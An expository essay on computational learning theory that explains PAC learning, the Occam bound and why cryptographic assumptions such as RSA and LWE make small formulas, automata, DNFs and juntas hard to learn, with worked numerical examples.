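# Cryptographic hardness of learning simple models, and what it implies for idealized agents

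## What does it mean to learn a rule efficiently?

Computational learning theory studies which rules a computer can learn from data, and how much data and computing time this takes. For example, a spam filter uses messages that people have marked as spam to find a rule for sorting future messages. One of the field's main results is that, if standard encryption is secure, some rules with very short descriptions can't be learned by any learner with a realistic amount of computing time. The reason is roughly that a good cipher is a short rule (a program and a key) whose outputs an outsider cannot predict, even after seeing a great many samples.

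Leslie Valiant set out the framework for these results in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming, and he required the machine to do so in a feasible number of steps. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sees much of the novelty in the second requirement, because statisticians already had theories of how much data a learner needs and Valiant also considered how much computation it needs.

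### Probably approximately correct

The inputs are strings of n bits, where each bit records whether an object has some attribute. A concept is a function that labels every string 1 or 0. A concept class is a set of concepts, and one of them, the target f, is the rule to learn. The learner is given the class but not the target. It receives labelled examples (x, f(x)), with each x drawn at random from a probability distribution D that is also unknown to the learner. From these examples it must produce a hypothesis h, which is a program for predicting labels. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a new x drawn from D.

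PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", is then the following demand. For every target in the class, every distribution D, and every choice of an error parameter ε and a confidence parameter δ between 0 and 1, the learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. (Valiant's own version used one parameter for both jobs and let the hypothesis err in one direction only. The form with two parameters is now standard.)

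Kearns, Li and colleagues explain the two allowances, ε and δ, in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning* with a program that learns to recognise lions. Midget lions may be so rare that none appears in training, so the program wrongly keeps "is large" in its rule. The rule will seldom fail as a result, because midget lions will be just as rare later on, and ε allows for these errors. But every lion in the sample might, by bad luck, be able to walk on two legs. The rule would then require this ability and fail on most lions. δ limits how often the learner may draw such a misleading sample.

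An efficient learner must also finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the size of the target's description, 1/ε and 1/δ. For n = 100, n³ steps is a million, while 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰.

A learner can efficiently learn conjunctions, which are ANDs of bits and negated bits. Suppose the inputs have four bits and the target is "x₁ AND NOT x₃". The learner starts with all eight possible conditions, x₁, NOT x₁, x₂, NOT x₂ and so on, and removes the conditions that each positive example violates. The positive example 1100 leaves x₁, x₂, NOT x₃ and NOT x₄. The positive example 1001 then removes x₂ and NOT x₄, leaving the target. The work per example is proportional to n, the number of bits.

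### The rules in question

Take 1,000 input bits and the rule "if x₁ is 1, output the opposite of x₃₇₅; otherwise output x₈₈₈", which is Servedio's example in other words. It depends on three bits out of the thousand, so it is a 3-junta: a k-junta is a rule that depends on at most k of its inputs, and the learner does not know which ones. The same rule is a small decision tree, a flow chart that looks at one bit at each fork and has an answer at each end. This tree looks at x₁, then at x₃₇₅ or x₈₈₈, and has four ends, or leaves. In logical notation the rule becomes

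(x₁ AND NOT x₃₇₅) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₈₈₈),

which is a DNF formula (for "disjunctive normal form"): an OR of ANDs of bits and negated bits. Each AND is a term, and this formula has two. Any k-junta is a decision tree with at most 2ᵏ leaves, and any tree with s leaves is a DNF with at most s terms, so a method that learned all small DNFs would learn small trees and small juntas too.

A general Boolean formula may nest its operations to any depth, as in "x₁ AND (x₂ OR NOT (x₃ AND x₄))". A Boolean circuit can be smaller than an equivalent formula because it can compute an intermediate result once and use it several times. For example, in "(g OR x₃) AND (NOT g OR x₄)" with g = x₁ AND x₂, a circuit computes g with one gate, while a formula has to write out "x₁ AND x₂" twice. Circuits of polynomial size can carry out any polynomial-time computation on inputs of a fixed length, which makes them the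 broadest class here.

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, reads a string symbol by symbol and keeps track only of its current state, which is one of finitely many. A DFA with the two states "even" and "odd" can check whether a string has an odd number of 1s. It starts in "even", switches state at each 1, stays in the same state at each 0, and accepts if it finishes in "odd". On 1011 it passes through odd, odd, even and odd, and accepts.

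A proper learner must state its hypothesis in the same form as the target, while an improper learner may output any program that runs fast. Three-term DNFs show how much this freedom can help. Finding a three-term DNF that fits a set of examples is as hard as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. (The translation makes each point a positive example and each link a negative one.) That problem is NP-complete, and hardly anyone expects a polynomial-time algorithm for it. But a three-term DNF can be multiplied out into an AND of ORs with at most three entries each, just as "(a AND b) OR (c AND d)" equals "(a OR c) AND (a OR d) AND (b OR c) AND (b OR d)". Only about (2n)³ such ORs exist, so an improper learner can treat each as a new input bit and run the algorithm for conjunctions.

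A hardness proof that rules out only proper learners may therefore just reflect an awkward choice of notation. Cryptographic hardness results are stronger because they also apply to improper learners.

### Few examples, much computing

How many examples would a learner need if it had unlimited computing power? Let H be a finite set of hypotheses that contains the target, and suppose the learner searches H until it finds a hypothesis that agrees with all m of its examples.

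Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. A given bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). H has at most |H| bad members, so the probability that any of them survives all m examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm). This is no more than δ as soon as

m ≥ (1/ε) (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

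The argument, usually called the Occam bound, goes back to *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987). *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) restates it in terms of description length. If ℓ bits are enough to write down any hypothesis in H, then ln |H| is at most ℓ ln 2, about 0.69ℓ, so the number of examples grows only in proportion to ℓ.

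A description length of ℓ = 1,000 bits is more than enough for any DFA with 64 states over the symbols 0 and 1. Each state needs two six-bit names for its successors and one bit for accept or reject, which makes 832 bits in all. With ℓ = 1,000, ln |H| is about 693. For an error of 1 percent and a confidence of 99 percent, the bound is 100 × (693.1 + 4.6), or roughly 69,800 examples. Cutting the risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only about 900 more. These numbers are tiny by the standards of modern data sets.

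Testing every candidate rule against the examples can still take far too long. A class with 1,000-bit descriptions can have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members, which is a 302-digit number. A machine that had tested 10¹⁸ candidates a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ of them. Servedio points out that the bound on examples applies even to the class of all polynomial-size circuits, so polynomially many examples are enough to learn any of them if the learner has exponential time.

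However, a large class can still be easy to learn. A parity function outputs 1 if some fixed subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. With 1,000 input bits there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ parity functions, so the Occam bound gives the same 69,800 examples as before. But each example is a linear equation in the unknown subset, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving such equations, finds a consistent parity function within seconds on an ordinary computer. Whether a class is easy or hard depends on whether its structure lets an algorithm avoid exhaustive search.

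Any proof that a class cannot be learned efficiently has to rely on an unproved assumption. If P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, a learner could quickly find consistent hypotheses for any reasonable class, and computation would no longer be the obstacle. Most of the strong hardness results in this field rely on assumptions from cryptography.

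### Passive and active learners

So far the learner has passively received examples. An active learner asks questions. In a membership query, it picks an input x and receives the label f(x). In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete hypothesis h and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, which is an input on which h and f differ. Angluin (1988) studied these and several other types of query in *Queries and Concept Learning*. In practice, the answers could come from an experiment or, as Valiant suggested, from a human expert or a database of past observations.

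Equivalence queries look like the more powerful tool, since they reveal whether the learner has finished. For the purposes of PAC learning, though, random examples can stand in for them. The learner tests h on (1/ε) ln(1/δ) fresh examples, 461 of them when both parameters are 0.01. If h has error above ε, a counterexample turns up with probability at least 1 − δ. If none turns up, h is very probably good enough. (A learner that makes many such queries has to split δ among them.)

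Membership queries have no such substitute. In the earlier example of a 3-junta on 1,000 bits, no known method that uses random examples from an arbitrary distribution is much better than trying every set of three bits. There are about 166 million such sets, and for k-juntas the number grows roughly as nᵏ. With membership queries, the learner starts from two inputs that have different labels and, in one of them, flips half of the bits on which they differ. It queries the label of the new input, which must differ from the label of one of the original two. The learner keeps that pair, which differs on only half as many bits, and repeats the step. After about ten queries, it holds two inputs that have different labels but differ in a single bit, so that bit must be one of the three. Servedio gives the total time for a k-junta as polynomial in n and 2ᵏ. Membership queries also make DFAs faster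 to learn, through Angluin's algorithm L*, which uses both types of query.

### Where cryptography comes in

Modern cryptography depends on the same gap between having enough data and being able to use it. It is built on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate. A computer can find the product quickly, but no published algorithm for ordinary computers recovers the primes in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ.

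Public-key encryption uses a function that anyone can compute but that only the holder of some extra information, the trapdoor, can invert quickly. In Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Alice creates such a function, publishes a program for it and keeps the trapdoor secret. Bob applies the program to his message and sends the result. Alice uses the trapdoor to recover the message, which the eavesdropper Eve cannot read because she has only the same program as Bob.

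Kearns and Valiant contrast this with the one-time pad, in which Alice and Bob meet beforehand and share a table of random bits as long as everything they will ever send. Eve could not break the pad even with unlimited computing power, because no short rule decrypts the traffic. But Alice's trapdoor is a short rule, and Eve lacks only the computing time to find it.

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions, one for each secret key, that anyone with the key can evaluate quickly. Without the key, no polynomial-time test can distinguish a randomly chosen member of the family from a truly random function, even if the test chooses its own inputs and receives the outputs. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced pseudorandom functions in the mid-1980s, and Goldberg and colleagues note that they exist if and only if one-way functions do.

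Such a family cannot be learned in polynomial time. Suppose an efficient learner existed, and we let it query an unknown function that is either a member of the family or truly random. We then test its hypothesis on fresh random inputs. The hypothesis will be right nearly always if the function belongs to the family, but only about half the time if the function is random, because the labels on new inputs are then fresh coin flips. The learner would therefore give us an efficient way to tell the two apart, which the definition rules out. With a 128-bit key, by the Occam bound, only about 9,300 examples are enough for 1 percent error with 99 percent confidence, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ keys to search.

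Rivest's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* calls cryptanalysis and machine learning "sister fields" and matches the concepts of one to those of the other. The secret key corresponds to the target function, and the set of possible keys to the concept class. Codebreakers also distinguish attackers who only collect messages with their ciphertexts from attackers who choose which messages to have encrypted, much as learning theorists distinguish random examples from membership queries. Rivest adds that Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali drew a comparison with learning physics from experiments, and noted that their result means that some problems of that sort are very hard.

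Valiant had already pointed out in his 1984 paper, which mostly gives algorithms for learning particular classes, that a cipher that withstands attackers who choose their own messages is by definition a function that is easy to compute but not learnable. He called this "circumstantial evidence from cryptography" that the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not learnable, and cited new work by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali as a proof under the assumption that factoring is hard. If learnable classes were as limited as he suspected, he wrote, a teacher could convey a complicated concept only by breaking it into simple ones and presenting them in order, much as a programmer would. But polynomial-size circuits can express almost anything a computer does, so it is not very surprising that some of them are hard to learn. Valiant's remark left open whether small formulas and automata are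 also hard to learn, and Kearns and Valiant later proved that they are, under similar assumptions.

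## Why is a small automaton or formula hard to learn from random examples?

Kearns and Valiant presented their proof at a conference in 1989 and published the journal version in 1994. Earlier work on pseudorandom functions had already produced polynomial-size circuits that are hard to learn, but learning theorists mostly worked on much weaker classes, such as formulas and automata. So Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest rules that are as hard to learn as a good cipher is to break. They started with the rule that decrypts a public-key cipher and changed the form of its inputs until a small formula could compute the rule.

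### An eavesdropper makes her own examples

RSA is the best-known public-key cipher, and small numbers are enough to show how it works. Alice picks two primes, 5 and 11, and multiplies them to get N = 55. She publishes N together with an encrypting exponent, e = 3. A message is a number x from 0 to 54, and Bob encrypts it by computing x³ mod 55, the remainder when x³ is divided by 55. The message 7 becomes 13, because 7³ = 343 = 6 × 55 + 13.

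Alice used the primes 5 and 11 to find her secret decryption exponent, d = 27. She computed (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 and looked for a d such that 3d leaves remainder 1 when divided by 40. The exponent 27 works because 3 × 27 = 81 = 2 × 40 + 1, and a theorem of number theory guarantees that raising any ciphertext to the power 27 modulo 55 gives back the message. Someone who knows only 55 and 3 can find d by factoring 55, which is trivial for a number this small but not for a product of two 300-digit primes.

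Eve, the eavesdropper, wants to learn a rule that turns a ciphertext into the last bit of its message, which is 1 for odd messages and 0 for even ones. She can get examples without seeing Alice decrypt anything. She picks a message at random, encrypts it with the public key, and labels the ciphertext with the message's last bit. The message 7 gives her the example (13, 1), 8 gives (17, 0) and 9 gives (14, 1). These are correct random examples of Alice's decryption rule, and Eve can make as many as she has time for.

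Suppose there is an efficient learner for a class that contains this rule. Eve runs it on her own examples and receives a hypothesis h. When Bob later sends a random message, its ciphertext comes from the same distribution as her training examples, so h will probably predict the message's last bit. Eve only needs to run h, so it can be a formula, a neural network or any other program that runs fast. The argument therefore applies to improper learners as well as proper ones.

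Eve can recover the whole message by using h to predict the last bits of several related messages. Suppose for the moment that h is always right, and that Eve has intercepted the ciphertext 13. If she multiplies it by 2³ = 8, she gets 104 mod 55 = 49, which is an encryption of twice the message because (2x)³ = 8x³. If x is below 27.5, then 2x is less than 55 and therefore even, but if x is above 27.5, the remainder is 2x − 55, which is odd. So the last bit that h predicts for 49 shows which half of the range contains x. She does the same for 4x, 8x and so on, halving the range each time. The six predictions are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which narrow the range to between about 6.9 and 7.7, so the message is 7. For a key of 2,048 bits she needs about 2,048 predictions.

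This search breaks down if h is often wrong. However, Alexi and colleagues proved in 1988 that even a very unreliable but efficient h is enough to recover the whole message efficiently. It needs to predict the last bit with probability at least 1/2 + 1/p(l), where l is the length of N and p is any fixed polynomial. Kearns and Valiant could therefore extend their result to weak learners, which only have to do slightly better than guessing.

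### Moving the work into the input

Eve's attack works with any learner whose class contains the decryption rule, so the remaining question is how simple that rule can be. With only the ciphertext as input, the rule doesn't look simple, because it has to raise the ciphertext to a large power. A computer does this by squaring the number repeatedly and then multiplying some of the results together. Each squaring needs the result of the one before it. A 2,048-bit exponent takes about 2,000 squarings in a row, and no known circuit avoids such a long chain.

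Kearns and Valiant removed the chain by putting the squares into the input. Each example lists the ciphertext z and its repeated squares z², z⁴, z⁸ and so on, all modulo N, followed by the public key. For the ciphertext 13, the list begins as follows.

| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 13, modulo 55 | 13 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 31 |
| Part of 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

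Kearns and Valiant's general definition adds the next two squares, 26 and 16, but this key doesn't need them. To decrypt, Alice multiplies all the numbers in the list except the third, 16. The product of 13 and 4 is 52. Multiplying 52 by 36 gives 1,872, which is 2 modulo 55, and multiplying 2 by 31 gives 62, which is 7 modulo 55. The last bit of 7 is 1, so the label is 1. Alice leaves out the third number for every message. For the ciphertext 17, the list is 17, 14, 31, 26 and 16. Leaving out 31 gives a product of 8 modulo 55, so the label is 0.

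The longer input doesn't weaken the cipher, because anyone who has the ciphertext can compute the squares. A learner that succeeds on the long inputs would therefore give Eve the same attack as before. But Alice's rule is now just to multiply some of the numbers together and read the last bit of the result, and the only secret is which numbers to multiply.

In this form, the task is like learning a parity function in that the learner has to find an unknown subset. But here the label is one bit of a product modulo N, and no known method turns such labels into linear equations that Gaussian elimination could solve.

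A small formula can compute the product because multiplication, unlike repeated squaring, doesn't need a long chain of steps. In 1986, Beame and colleagues showed how to multiply a list of numbers with a circuit whose depth, the longest path from an input to the output, grows only in proportion to log n. Any circuit can be turned into a formula by writing out each intermediate result every time the circuit uses it. If every gate has at most two inputs, each level at most doubles the size, so a circuit of depth D becomes a formula with at most 2ᴰ occurrences of input bits. When D = c log₂ n, this bound is nᶜ, which is polynomial in n. Converting a circuit with thousands of squarings in a row could produce a formula too large to write down.

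### From formulas to automata

A DFA with a reasonable number of states can't multiply long numbers in a single left-to-right pass. To get around this, Kearns and Valiant used a result of Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth, who in 1988 had introduced prediction-preserving reductions, a general way to carry hardness from one concept class to another.

A reduction from a class A to a class B needs a fast translation g of inputs that is the same for all targets. For every rule a in A, there must also be a rule b in B that is at most polynomially larger and satisfies b(g(x)) = a(x) for every input x. We can then use a learner for B to learn A. We translate each example x into g(x), keep its label, run the learner for B, and translate every new input before applying the hypothesis. We don't need to find b, because its existence guarantees that the learner for B will succeed. For example, three-term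 DNFs can be learned through a reduction to conjunctions in which each short OR becomes a new input bit. Kearns and Valiant instead used a reduction from formulas to DFAs to show that DFAs must be hard to learn, since formulas are.

The translation repeats the input. To evaluate the formula "(x₃ AND x₁) OR x₂" from left to right, a person looks at x₃, then x₁, then x₂, and can skip a bit whose value no longer matters. A DFA that reads the input once gets the bits in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ instead. But if the string contains the input three times, the DFA can use x₃ from the first copy, x₁ from the second and x₂ from the third. On 101, written as 101101101, it reads x₃ = 1 and then x₁ = 1, which makes the formula true, so it ignores the last copy and accepts. On 010, it reads x₃ = 0, ignores the second copy, and accepts after reading x₂ = 1 in the third.

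The DFA only has to track its position in the string and either the next bit to check or the final answer. The example takes at most 10 × 5 = 50 states. For a formula with s occurrences of its n input bits, the DFA needs s copies of the input and roughly s²n states, which is polynomial in n if s is. So a learner for small DFAs would also learn small formulas, and Eve could use it to attack RSA.

Kearns and Valiant also used repeated inputs to show that their hardness result holds even for formulas made only of ANDs and ORs in which no variable appears twice. If every input contains s copies of each bit and s copies of its negation, each occurrence of a variable in the original formula can use its own copy, and the formula no longer needs NOT.

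### The theorem and its assumptions

Kearns and Valiant proved that, for some fixed polynomial p, an efficient weak learner for Boolean formulas with n variables and size at most p(n) would give efficient randomised algorithms for inverting RSA, recognising quadratic residues, and factoring Blum integers. The same holds for DFAs of size at most p(n) that accept only strings of length n (with a possibly different p), and for polynomial-size threshold circuits of some constant depth. A threshold circuit is a simplified neural network in which each gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1.

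A weak learner in this theorem must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis that misclassifies less than a 1/2 − 1/q(n) fraction of the positive examples, and less than the same fraction of the negative ones, for some polynomial q. With n = 1,000 and q(n) = n², being right on more than 50.0001 percent of each kind would be enough. The hypothesis may be any program that runs in polynomial time. A learner would solve all three problems, so the hardness result holds if any one of them is hard.

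The quadratic residue problem is to decide whether a number is the remainder when some square is divided by N. Modulo 55, for example, 14 is a quadratic residue because 17² = 289 = 5 × 55 + 14. A quick test, the Jacobi symbol, rules out half of the numbers that share no prime factor with N. Modulo 55, 20 of the 40 such numbers pass the test, and 10 of these 20 are residues. Cryptographers assume that, for large N, no efficient algorithm that isn't given N's prime factors can do noticeably better than guessing which of the numbers that pass are residues.

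Making examples is harder here than with RSA. Eve gets positive examples by squaring random numbers. She could get negative examples by multiplying a non-residue that passes the test by random squares, but she has no way to recognise such a non-residue. In Kearns and Valiant's proof, she picks a number that passes, which is a non-residue half of the time, and trains the learner as if it were one. She then checks the hypothesis on new squares, whose labels she knows, and on random numbers that pass the test, about half of which it should accept. If the hypothesis fails, she starts again with another number.

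A Blum integer is a product of two primes that both leave the remainder 3 on division by 4, such as 7 × 11 = 77. Blum integers are connected to learning through a cipher that squares the message modulo a Blum integer N. Michael Rabin showed in 1979 that any efficient method for undoing the squaring could also be used to factor N. For example, 9 and 2 are both square roots of 4 modulo 77, and their difference, 9 − 2 = 7, is a factor of 77. Kearns and Valiant used a version of this cipher in which the last bit of the message is again as hard to predict as the whole message. Anyone who can factor N can also solve the other two problems for that N, so the assumption that factoring is hard is the safest of the three. A large quantum computer could factor N, though, which is partly why later hardness results use learning with errors (LWE), a problem about noisy linear equations.

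The construction also works for other ciphers. If a class can express each bit of a trapdoor function's decryption rule once the key is known, an efficient learner for that class would break the function, because Eve could train one hypothesis for each bit of the message. But assuming only that some trapdoor function exists guarantees just that decryption takes polynomial time, which is enough to show that circuits are hard to learn but not that formulas are. Kearns and Valiant needed particular ciphers because they had to know what computations decryption involves.

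If a randomly generated RSA key is nearly always safe, as it must be for RSA to be useful, then a learner fails on typical targets of this kind, not just a few contrived ones. But the input distribution is very special. Every input with positive probability is a list of successive squares modulo a particular N, and Kearns and Valiant label all other strings 0. On uniformly random strings, a hypothesis that always answers 0 would almost never be wrong. So the theorem rules out learners that work for every distribution, as PAC learning requires, but leaves open whether the same formulas are hard to learn from more ordinary data.

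"Small" here means polynomial in the length of the input, which can be up to 4l² + 8l + 2 bits with l-bit primes. For the 1,024-bit primes of a common RSA key, that is up to about 4.2 million bits, and the formula and the DFA are larger still. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a DFA with 64 states is hard to learn.

### Finding the smallest automaton

Earlier hardness results for DFAs concerned a different task. In the minimum consistent DFA problem, the input is a set of strings to accept and a set to reject, and the task is to find the smallest DFA that gets all of them right. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that this is NP-hard. Shrinking a given DFA without changing which strings it accepts is a separate problem with well-known fast algorithms. In Gold's problem, the DFA may do anything on strings outside the sample, and the difficulty is in choosing what it should do there.

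The difficulty depends on gaps in the data. If the sample contains every string up to some length, a method of Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin finds the smallest DFA in polynomial time, but Angluin showed that the problem is NP-hard when even a small fraction of the strings is missing. Approximating the smallest DFA is also hard. Li and Vazirani showed that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of 9/8 of the smallest size, and Pitt and Warmuth proved a much stronger result in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*. If opt is the number of states of the smallest consistent DFA, then unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a consistent DFA with fewer than optᵏ states, for any constant k. This remains true if the algorithm may answer with a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states, or with a regular expression.

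Pitt and Warmuth's proof that finding a fairly small consistent DFA is NP-hard doesn't show that DFAs are hard to learn, even assuming P ≠ NP. By the Occam bound, an algorithm that always found such a DFA would be a PAC learner, but a PAC learner doesn't have to find one. It may predict well with a huge DFA or with no DFA at all, and even the automata used in the proof are easy to predict.

These automata respond only to how many times each symbol appears, not to the order, and their start state is their only accepting state. Consider a DFA that accepts a string if the number of a's plus twice the number of b's is divisible by 3. It accepts "ab" and "aaa", which have the symbol counts (1, 1) and (3, 0). Three times the first pair minus the second is (0, 3), so it must also accept "bbb". In general, the DFA accepts every string whose counts are a sum or difference of counts it accepts, because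 reading an accepted string returns it to the start state. A learner can therefore store the counts of the positive examples and accept a new string exactly when adding and subtracting the stored counts can produce its counts. Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth proved that this kind of learning is efficient. Finding a small DFA can therefore be hard even when predicting its answers is easy.

For a long time it wasn't clear whether the hardness of finding small DFAs rules out proper learners, because a proper learner's DFA may grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly. Board and Pitt showed in 1992 that proper learning is possible exactly if an efficient algorithm can find consistent DFAs within such a bound. Pitt and Warmuth had excluded only rather slow growth. They showed that no efficient algorithm stays within a factor of about n^(1/14) of the size of the smallest consistent DFA,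 where n is the total number of bits in the sample. For a sample of 10¹⁴ bits, this factor is only 10.

Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014) proved in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* that, for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to tell samples that some DFA of size n^ε fits from samples that no DFA smaller than n^(1−ε) fits. A DFA that memorises the sample has about n states, so it is hard even to tell samples with a very short explanation from samples that a DFA can do little more than memorise. DFAs are therefore not properly PAC-learnable unless NP = RP, where RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve, erring only when the answer is yes. The assumption that NP ≠ RP is necessary, because if the two were equal, a randomised learner could efficiently find the smallest consistent DFA.

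Proper learners thus fail if NP ≠ RP, an assumption only slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, while Kearns and Valiant's result for improper learners assumes that breaking RSA, recognizing quadratic residues or factoring integers is hard. Pitt asked in 1989 whether the hardness of improper learning could also be based on NP ≠ RP, and Chalermsook and colleagues think it probably can't. They cite Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, who showed in 2008 that many standard ways of deriving the hardness of improper learning from NP-hard problems can't work unless the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on top of NP, collapses, which most complexity theorists don't expect.

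## How simple can a rule be and still be hard to learn?

Kearns and Valiant proved that small formulas and DFAs are hard to learn if factoring is hard. Later proofs show hardness for much simpler classes, including intersections of halfspaces, DNF formulas, regular expressions, and juntas that depend on far fewer than log N of their N input bits. (Logarithms in this section are base 2, so log N is about 20 for a million bits.) These newer proofs assume that problems other than factoring are hard. The most widely studied of these problems is learning with errors (LWE).

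### Noisy equations and halfspaces

LWE is about linear equations modulo a number q. The secret is a vector s of n digits, each between 0 and q − 1. A sample consists of a random vector a and the number a · s + e modulo q, where a · s is the sum of the products of matching digits and e is a small random error. The task is to distinguish a list of such samples from a list in which each vector is paired with a random number instead. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would find s from about n samples. But elimination multiplies and adds equations, so the errors soon grow too large for it to recover s.

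Oded Regev introduced learning with errors (LWE) in 2005 and built a public-key cipher on it. In a small example, the modulus q is 101, Alice's secret is (4, 7), and she publishes three samples.

| Random vector | Exact value modulo 101 | Error | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3) | 61 | +1 | 62 |
| (25, 8) | 55 | −1 | 54 |
| (6, 90) | 48 | +2 | 50 |

To encrypt a bit, Bob adds up a random selection of the rows. If he picks the first and third rows, he gets the vector u = (16, 93) and the number w = 62 + 50 = 112, which is 11 modulo 101. To send the bit 0, he sends u and w as they are. To send the bit 1, he first adds 50 (half of 101, rounded down) to w, making it 61. Alice computes u · s = 16 × 4 + 93 × 7 = 715, which is 8 modulo 101, and subtracts it from w. She gets 3 for the bit 0 and 53 for the bit 1. The extra 3 is the sum of the two rows' errors, which is small enough that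 she can still tell whether the result is near 0 or near 50. As with RSA, Eve can encrypt bits she chooses to make as many examples of Alice's decryption rule as she likes.

Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used this cipher in 2009 to show that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn. A halfspace is a rule that compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, such as "2x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ ≥ 1". Linear programming efficiently finds a halfspace that fits the examples, so single halfspaces are easy to learn. An intersection of halfspaces outputs 1 only if several such comparisons all hold. As Servedio explains, Klivans and Sherstov wrote Regev's decryption rule as an intersection of comparisons that may contain products of two input bits. Treating each product as a new input bit turns these comparisons into ordinary halfspaces.

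If no polynomial-time algorithm solves LWE, no efficient algorithm can learn intersections of Nᶜ halfspaces on N bits, for any constant c > 0. In *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2024), Stefan Tiegel showed that learning is still hard when the number of halfspaces is any function that grows faster than log log N. His result is for inputs made of real numbers instead of bits, and it relies on a stronger assumption, that even quantum computers need nearly exponential time to find approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

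### DNF formulas and regular expressions

The method for three-term DNFs extends to any fixed number of terms k and takes time n^O(k) on n variables. In 2014, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz proposed that DNFs are hard to learn when the number of terms grows with n, based on a new and rather strong assumption about random constraint problems. Allen and colleagues soon refuted the assumption with an efficient algorithm, but other researchers then reached similar conclusions from safer assumptions.

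In 2016, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz showed that DNFs are hard to learn as soon as the number of terms grows faster than log n, assuming that random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute. A K-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of K variables or their negations. A given assignment satisfies a random three-variable clause with probability 7/8, so a random formula with more than about 5.2 such clauses per variable almost certainly has no satisfying assignment. To refute a formula, an algorithm must certify that it is unsatisfiable, and the algorithm must never certify a satisfiable one. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assumed that, for every d, no efficient algorithm can refute typical random formulas with n variables and nᵈ clauses if K is large enough. As with pseudorandom functions, the connection to learning is that a learner can tell correct labels from random ones.

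Daniely and Vardi went further in 2021 using a pseudorandom generator that Oded Goldreich had proposed. It stretches a secret random seed of n bits into a much longer string. Each output bit is a fixed function P of k seed bits, whose positions are random but public. The generator is called local because k doesn't grow with n. Daniely and Vardi assumed that for any constant c, some choice of k and P makes nᶜ output bits look random to every efficient algorithm.

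In Daniely and Vardi's proof, the generator's seed determines the rule to learn. Each example is a list of k positions, and its label is the output of a function P on the seed bits at those positions. Suppose the seed is 10110 and P outputs 1 if the first chosen bit is 1 and the second is 0. A real generator needs a more complicated P. The label is then 1 exactly when the first position is neither 2 nor 5 and the second is not 1, 3 or 4. If each position is encoded as five input bits, with a 1 at that position and 0s elsewhere, this condition is an AND of five negated bits. The full rule is a DNF with one such term for each k-bit pattern that P accepts, so it has at most 2ᵏ terms, no matter how long the seed is.

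Ruling out a learner that uses more examples requires a generator with more output bits and perhaps a larger k. DNFs are therefore hard to learn whenever the number of terms grows with n, however slowly. No result could lower this threshold, because DNFs with a constant number of terms are easy to learn. In 2025, Applebaum, Bui and colleagues also based the hardness of learning DNFs on the problem of finding a hidden parity function from equations that each contain only a few variables and are sometimes wrong.

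Regular expressions are the search patterns that programmers use to find, say, house numbers in a column of addresses. They combine symbols by concatenation, choice and repetition. Every DFA has an equivalent regular expression and vice versa, but the translation can increase the length exponentially in either direction, so Kearns and Valiant's theorem doesn't settle whether short regular expressions are hard to learn. Attias, Reyzin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions*, proved that they are by translating DNFs. For example, the formula

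(x₁ AND NOT x₃ AND x₄) OR (NOT x₂ AND x₃)

becomes the expression 1(0|1)01 | (0|1)01(0|1), where the vertical bar means "or". Each term turns into a pattern with one place per variable, and a variable that the term doesn't mention becomes (0|1). With m terms and n variables, the length of the expression is proportional to mn.

Attias and colleagues also proved that short regular expressions are hard to learn from uniformly random strings, assuming that local generators exist. Daniely and Vardi had already shown the same for DFAs, a question Kearns and Valiant had left open because their result used special inputs. By contrast, DNFs have been known since 1990 to be learnable from uniform examples in time n^O(log n), but nobody knows whether polynomial time is possible.

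### A rule that reads only a few bits

A DNF with few terms may still use every input bit. Can a rule be hard to learn if it ignores nearly all of its input? Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson showed in 2010 that juntas on about log N bits are hard to learn, but they relied on two assumptions that they had introduced themselves. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, derived the hardness of even smaller juntas from LWE. (He developed the proof with the help of AI tools, mainly OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra.)

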